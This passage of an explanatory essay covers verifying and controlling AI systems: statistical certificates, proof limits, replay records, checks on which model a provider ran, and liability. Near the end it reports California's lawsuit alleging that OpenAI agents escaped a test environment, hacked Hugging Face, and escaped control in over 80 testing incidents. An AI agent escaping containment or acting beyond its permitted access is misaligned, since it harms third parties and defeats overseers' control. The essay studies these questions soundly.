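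Proving that violations are rare would be a more valuable use of the method, but it is still weak at this. In the toxicity test, the average upper and lower limits for each model were at least 20 percentage points apart. The results also cover only sampling at a temperature of 1, and developers need access to the model's probabilities to use the method.

Wadhwa and colleagues also used their program to check whether reasoning models' final answers are consistent with their reasoning. They collected reasoning samples in which the draft code passed the security check, then bounded the probability that the final answer would fail it. They proved that this probability was above 10% for 22% of the samples from one model and 49% from another. Verifying only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

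### Certificates for many prompts

A limit for one prompt does not apply to others. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore drew 300 prompts at random for each task and used the proportion proven risky to estimate the proportion in the whole collection. For every model, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the email test were risky. This estimate is statistical, like the confidence bounds from ordinary testing, although the statement about each sampled prompt is certain.

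Another statistical method, randomised smoothing, protects a decision against small changes to the input. Suppose a filter must decide whether a prompt is harmful. It makes thousands of copies of the prompt, keeps each word in a copy with a probability of 20%, classifies all the copies, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who replaces one word can affect only the 20% or so of copies that contain it. If 75% of the copies were classified as harmful before the change, at least 55% still will be, and the decision stays the same. With two replaced words, up to 36% of the copies could change, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also does not show that the original decision was right, and a filter may classify a prompt poorly when four-fifths of its words are missing.

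Wadhwa and colleagues list similar statistical certificates for bias, risks in long conversations, and an agent's choice of tools. They also compare their program with a 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues that computes only a lower limit on the probability of harmful content, so it can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

### Questions that no program can always answer

For some requirements, no general method of verification exists. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D reads its own text, H's output about D must therefore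 be wrong, so H cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, except trivial properties that all programs have or all lack. For example, no method can always determine whether an arbitrary program will ever print a customer's address. People can still prove such properties of particular programs, and engineers can write programs that are easy to verify.

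Neither result applies to a language model with a limit on the length of its answers. Each forward pass has a fixed number of steps, and the answer must end at the limit. In principle, a computer could therefore generate every possible text up to that length and check each one, provided that a program can check the requirement. A program can check whether a text contains a given address, but it cannot check in general whether code is secure, which is why Wadhwa and colleagues used a fixed list of insecure patterns. Both results do apply to an agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited data, because such an agent can carry out any computation.

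Checking every text is possible only in principle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. A billion computers that each checked a billion texts a second for the age of the universe would get through about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit texts to a model and observe the results must, in the worst case, check every text, because any it skips could be the one that breaks the rule. The paper recommends restricting the inputs to sets with a simple structure, such as all texts that fit a certain pattern, so that one proof can cover many texts.

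### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Until recently, many arguments that such searches must be slow rested on an unproved assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is whether yes-or-no values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

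2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

For very large n, this grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the hypothesis had implied many other problems were hard. Those conclusions may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. Anyone who used it to argue that verifying a network must take exponential time now needs another argument. The NP-completeness of verification, Turing's and Rice's theorems, and the point about checking every text do not depend on the hypothesis. The P versus NP question, which asks whether every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, also remains open.

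The new algorithm has no practical use for verification. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* explains that it tries every combination of values unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will beat the standard practical method for such problems. The algorithm also gives no faster method for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT also adds variables, so the algorithm may not help verifiers even in theory.

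### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A proof can avoid checking every input if it uses knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small single-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, running the network on all 16.8 million lists would prove its exact accuracy. But if researchers have found that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it, they can compare the attention that each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers attracts. They then calculate how much the rest of the network could interfere, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy with far less computation.

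The method also tests explanations, which is useful when several fit the same network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum. A faithful explanation gives a higher minimum for the same amount of computation. If the explanation is wrong, the minimum is still valid but too low to be useful. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach.

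The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody has explained. Suppose an answer wins by a margin of 5, and 100 unexplained terms can each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and their total rarely exceeds 2 in either direction. A proof has to allow for the case in which they all have the same sign and add up to 10, so it fails even though the answer would almost certainly still win. In a network with many layers, these allowances multiply. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which would be easier to make but would no longer be proofs. Their networks also lacked some standard parts of a language model, and the researchers learned nothing new about the networks from the proofs.

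### Proving that a whole system is safe

The most ambitious plan is to prove that an AI system will not cause harm in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in 2024 as "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than ruling it out.

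One argument for the plan is that AI has become very good at proofs. Fortnow notes that a computer has produced a formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that AI models now find proofs themselves instead of only filling in the details. If writing the proof was the part that took the most work, the plan looks more feasible than it did in 2024. The AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small, separate program can check every step.

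Critics reply that the hard part is specifying harm and modelling the world, which better provers do not make easier. Wadhwa and colleagues, who support formal verification, acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Their toxicity proofs rely on another neural network to score the text, so they establish only that this network would flag it, and they do not cover veiled threats that the network fails to detect.

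Modelling the world causes similar trouble, even in small systems. One problem in the 2026 verification competition concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. No formula describes every image the camera could take, so the researchers had another network generate images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the scene. The proof covers every image this generator can produce, but not a puddle or a parked truck that it never draws. Another problem, about a small drone, uses a network trained to approximate the drone's motion instead of the laws of physics.

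A valid safety proof can fail to protect a patient if it rests on a false assumption about them. Suppose a controller doses insulin according to a world model in which each unit lowers blood sugar by at most 40 points, and it never gives more than would bring the level down to 100. At a level of 180, it gives two units. If the patient has been exercising and each unit actually lowers the level by 60, blood sugar falls to 60, which is dangerously low.

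Defenders can answer that engineers face this problem with bridges and aircraft too, and that a written assumption is easier to criticise than an unwritten one. For example, a doctor who read the insulin model could object that it leaves out exercise. This answer is convincing for systems that do a narrow job in well-understood surroundings. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because the assistant's effects depend on how people react to what it writes, and nobody has a model of human behaviour precise enough to support a proof.

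Engineers can still prove narrow guarantees about a large system when those guarantees do not depend on the model's behaviour. If the payment software rejects every refund above $100 without a person's approval, they can prove that no such refund goes through, whatever the language model writes. But the agent could pay out $500 in five refunds of $100 without violating the specification. The engineers would have to notice this gap, write a rule about totals and prove that the software enforces it.

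## What the limits mean for control and responsibility

Few people who control an AI system need to predict its exact next output. What they need to predict depends on the task.

| Task | What people have to predict | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying an incident | The exact output | A full record of the original run |
| Certifying a component | A limit that holds under all permitted conditions | A proof, or a design that enforces the limit |
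| Deciding on a release | How often something will go wrong | Tests and records from similar use |
| Monitoring and stopping | Nothing, if they notice trouble in time | Observation, and the power to intervene |

The last task works only if someone can notice a problem and act before the harm becomes permanent. If a bank can reverse payments for two days, a clerk who checks an agent's refunds every evening can recover a wrong one, but can't take back a customer's address that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

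### What Waymo's crash rate covers

Waymo has good evidence about how often its robotaxis crash, even though nobody can say when a particular robotaxi will next brake or change lanes. Over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

Those two figures imply about 185 crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. A count of 185 could easily be 27 higher or lower by chance, which would put the reduction between about 79% and 85%. The evidence on serious injuries is thinner. Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

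An average can also hide a place where the cars do worse. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin, one of the four, its rate was higher than theirs.

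On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrections that followed similar incidents in May, and the department called them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

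The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Waymo stated in an earlier edition of its analysis that its benchmark was human crash rates on surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways. Also, a car that drives into a closed work zone adds to the count of injury crashes only if it hits something and hurts someone.

A problem of this kind could go unnoticed even in a crash rate that covered every road. Suppose a fleet drove 2% of its miles on roads where it crashed five times as often as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate would be only 8% higher than if those roads were as safe as the rest, and a count of 185 crashes can vary by more than that by chance.

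The department saw the same failure recur, withdrew permission for the roads where it happened, and left the cars running on city streets. It did not have to predict which car would enter a work zone next. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that its correction works. Another 100 million miles of city driving would do little to show that, because the missing evidence is about freeway work zones.

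### Certifying parts of an aircraft

Good average performance is not enough for an airliner, where one failure could kill everyone on board. For large airliners, regulators expect any failure that would cause the loss of the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, by the earlier rule that n runs without a failure support a limit of about 3/n. Aircraft makers therefore rely on backup systems and design analysis as well as tests.

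Learned components make that analysis harder, because engineers cannot trace each weight to a requirement as they can a line of code. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a component will operate, estimate how far its test performance will carry over to new data from those conditions, and check that it stays stable when its inputs change slightly. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use.

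Freezing the weights helps make a test repeatable but does not show how the network will behave on untested inputs, which is why the European guidance also covers stability and behaviour on new data. A chatbot that accepts any text would be difficult to certify in this way, because its makers could hardly define its operating conditions. Engineers can still put it behind an ordinary program that enforces a limit, such as the cap on refunds, and certify that program.

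### What to record for a replay

Replaying an answer exactly requires records made when the answer was generated. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested unmodified serving software on NVIDIA chips and found that repeated runs under the same conditions nearly always matched to the last bit. A company that wants to replay its answers can therefore let the batch size vary and record it, which takes one whole number per forward pass, instead of using slower batch-invariant kernels.

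| What to record | What it determines |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including hidden instructions and any inserted date | The network's input |
| The exact weights, in the number format the server used | The network's function |
| The type of chip, and how the chips shared the work | Rounding and the order of addition |
| The versions of all software, including kernels | Rounding and the order of addition |
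| The batch size at each forward pass | Which kernel ran, and how it grouped its sums |
| The temperature, other sampling settings and the random number generator's state | Which token the sampler picked |
| For an agent, everything it read from tools, files and web pages | The input to its later steps |

Cankaya's own list covers only the arithmetic, so it leaves out the sampling settings. If the server batches requests that are at different stages, the company also has to record each request's stage and length. The content of the other requests never made a difference in the tests, so an auditor does not need to see other customers' conversations.

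A replay can fail if the record omits a small detail, such as the software version. Switching between two older versions of NVIDIA's software changed the network's internal vectors by 1% to 5%. In a few models with compressed weights, a kernel let the cores add their results in whatever order they finished, and no practical record would make those runs repeatable. Changing the kernel fixed this for one of these models, Qwen3-8B.

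The auditor may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA GPU. On a small Qwen model, its results matched those of the real chips in every bit Cankaya compared.

A record needs more than the seed to reproduce a random number generator's draws. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, point out that the state of one common generator, the Mersenne Twister, consists of at least 624 whole numbers and an index, far more than an ordinary seed can hold. They also copied complete states between software libraries and found that this did not always reproduce the same draws. PyTorch's version of another generator, Philox, differs so much from the original algorithm that they could not make the two match. A recorded state is therefore useful only with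 the name and version of the library that used it.

Some services sell replayability. *EigenAI* (2026) describes one that fixes the chip type, software versions, kernels and seeds, and issues a signed receipt for each answer. Customers normally accept the answer, but anyone who disputes it can have it recomputed.

### Research results that change with the run

Researchers face a milder version of the same problem when they use language models to produce data. An economist might have a model score thousands of company reports as positive or negative, then test whether the scores predict share prices. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, July 2026) examines this kind of work using corporate filings and lists four reasons why the scores can change between identical requests: deliberate sampling, unannounced updates to the model, rounding, and the way some models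 route each token to different blocks of neurons. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the deliberate sampling.

Coqueret and colleagues follow these differences through to the regressions, the statistical estimates of how one quantity changes with another. The standard formula for random measurement error shows why a regression can suffer even if the scores look stable. If the true scores have variance V, and each run adds unrelated noise with variance N, then averaging n runs gives

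estimated slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + N/n)

With V = 1 and N = 0.25, the slope estimated from a single run is 80% of its true value, and averaging five runs raises it to about 95%. Kim shows that measures based on a single run can also make an effect look statistically significant when it is not.

Averaging cannot remove a consistent error, such as always scoring large companies too favourably. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) show with three datasets that the choice of measurement can reverse the sign of a regression result, turning an apparent increase into a decrease. Correcting the scores with a sample that experts have labelled by hand removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. Combining several open-weight models recovers much of the lost precision.

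Coqueret and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution, and they propose a reporting standard for articles and their accompanying data and code. They consider exact reproduction generally impossible with commercial models accessed over the internet. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want researchers to publish their code, prompts, labelling instructions, training data and trained models. They would count a replication as successful if it produced the same distribution of results, even if individual outputs differed.

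Two recent papers apply this distinction to their own work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), on AI-written clinical notes, tells readers to expect a rerun to reproduce "our verdicts and our rates, not our strings". *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) releases the programs its models wrote so that anyone can repeat the analysis exactly, but warns that asking the models for new programs would produce a new sample. Saving the outputs takes little effort and lets others repeat the analysis even if the provider later withdraws the model. Researchers also need several runs, because the saved outputs do not show whether another run would have led to a different conclusion.

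Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that people who label texts by hand are inconsistent too. In a 2024 study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, a locally installed Llama model varied less over several months than human workers did, while the commercial models varied more. The study used only one pool of workers, so it does not show how much the results would have changed with different people.

### Checking which model a provider ran

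A customer who pays for a named model usually cannot tell whether the provider ran it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a provider could save money by substituting something cheaper for a small share of requests, and that the text alone would not reveal the substitution. Rounding makes checking difficult because even an honest provider's results may differ slightly from the checker's.

*DiFR* (2025) deals with this by measuring how much honest results vary. The checker uses the claimed weights, number format, sampling settings and seed to recompute a score for each token the provider returned. Scores from many honest set-ups establish the normal range, and the checker flags a provider whose scores fall outside it.

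The three-colour example shows why a checker can tell the two kinds of difference apart. Rounding might move the boundaries between the colours by 0.001, which would change the token for at most about one draw in 500. If the provider had secretly used a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, about 28% of draws would give a different token. A checker who knew the draws would notice this after a few dozen tokens.

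Cankaya's method removes the allowance for rounding, because an honest record must match exactly. The auditor also does not have to check everything. If a provider misreports a share p of its records, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that this would take about three server processors running for a day, and at least ten times as many if they imitate a GPU's rounding. These checks control the rate of false records, so they would probably miss a single false one among millions.

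Both methods require the checker to have the weights, which most companies keep secret. *FlashProve-Next* aims to avoid this with a mathematical proof that any customer could check on an ordinary computer. The proof would show that the provider ran the configuration it had committed to, apart from a small permitted share of errors, without revealing the weights or the network's size.

A successful check identifies the model but does not show whether the model is safe or how its developer trained it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* argues that outsiders could audit a model's origins only if they could rebuild it bit for bit. They would need the training code and data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software and the hardware. That is far more than they would need to replay an answer, and no current open-source standard guarantees it.

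### Proving fault after harm

If a system harms someone, that person may have to prove why the harm happened. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of liability. Under fault-based liability, the victim has to show that someone was careless or intended the harm, and that this caused it. Under product liability in the European Union, the victim has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the harm resulted from a risk for which the defendant is responsible.

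Unpredictable and opaque systems make the first two difficult. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that even an expert with the defendant's documents, training data and logs may struggle to connect a fault to a particular output. Victims are also at a disadvantage because developers know the system far better. Legal scholars' proposed remedies include making the defendant disprove fault, presuming a defect unless the defendant shows otherwise, and extending strict liability.

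The dispute over counterfactuals could decide such a case. Civil courts commonly ask whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the fault. Suppose that a careless sentence in a company's hidden instructions raises the rate of dangerous advice from 2% to 3%, and someone follows the advice and is hurt. As in the earlier example, the probability that the harm would have been avoided without the sentence is 98% with a fresh draw, but 33% if the draw stays fixed and the sampling rule is stable. The victim would win on this point only under the fresh-draw reading.

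A court would probably find the second figure more relevant, since the first is high for any rare outcome. But if the company had kept the draws, an expert could remove the sentence, rerun that answer and see what the system would have produced. Only the company can keep this record, and it would have a reason to keep it if it had to disprove causation whenever the record was missing.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

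Courts in negligence cases generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the kind that occurred, so a developer might be liable even if nobody could have predicted the specific output that caused it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was burned in an explosion. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the workers could have foreseen that a child might get burned, even though they could not have foreseen the explosion.

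Forecasts of rates fit this test well. If a company knows that its model gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 answers, it can expect about ten such answers in a million. It does not know which customers will receive them or their exact wording, but it can foresee the harm well enough to decide whether to add a safeguard.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises this issue on a larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI had called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face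 hack*).

Both descriptions could be accurate, because an attack can be the first of its size and still be of a familiar kind. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and did not monitor its experiments adequately. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. These incidents could show that OpenAI knew what kind of thing might happen, but only those from before July are relevant to whether it could have foreseen this attack.

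OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it is a weak argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the problem, because a problem the whole industry recognises is easier to foresee. The company also points to the safeguards and detailed reports that followed the attack.

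The state is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than for negligence, so the court may not apply the ordinary test of foreseeability. The state wants orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. It doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the agents' exact commands to get any of these.

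### When variety is worth keeping

Repeatability helps with control because it lets engineers reproduce a fault and check whether they have fixed it. Bertrand and colleagues give the example of a network that usually reaches 91% to 94% accuracy in training but reaches only 74% in one run. Unless the researcher can repeat that run, they have no systematic way to find out whether the order of the data, the starting weights or some other random choice caused the low accuracy. Repeatability also lets a company give the same answer to two customers who ask the same question.

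The usual objection to making outputs repeatable is that it makes a system less creative. Yu (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Volatility*, found that variation in a model's judgements of financial news led to even larger variation in investment returns. Lowering the temperature could steady the judgements but reduce creativity, while combining several outputs required more computation. Losing creativity matters little when labelling news, but it matters more when suggesting titles or designs, where ten identical answers are hardly more useful than one. Recorded random draws can also supply varied answers, without the unrepeatable noise that Karelin and colleagues value.

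Variety also matters when many people or agents rely on the same model. Suppose ten employers use one model to screen CVs, and a borderline applicant has a 50% chance of rejection. If the employers use identical prompts and the same seed, one arbitrary draw decides every application, so there is a 50% chance that all ten reject the applicant. If each employer draws independently, that chance falls to about 0.1%, although the average number of rejections is five in both cases.

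Agents that need to spread out have a similar difficulty. If a thousand delivery agents choose the same charging station because they have the same information, most will have to wait. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) finds that asking such agents to choose at random may not be enough, because their shared inputs make the group's choices less random. Drawing a separate random number for each agent outside the model, and recording it, would spread the agents out and still let an engineer replay what happened.
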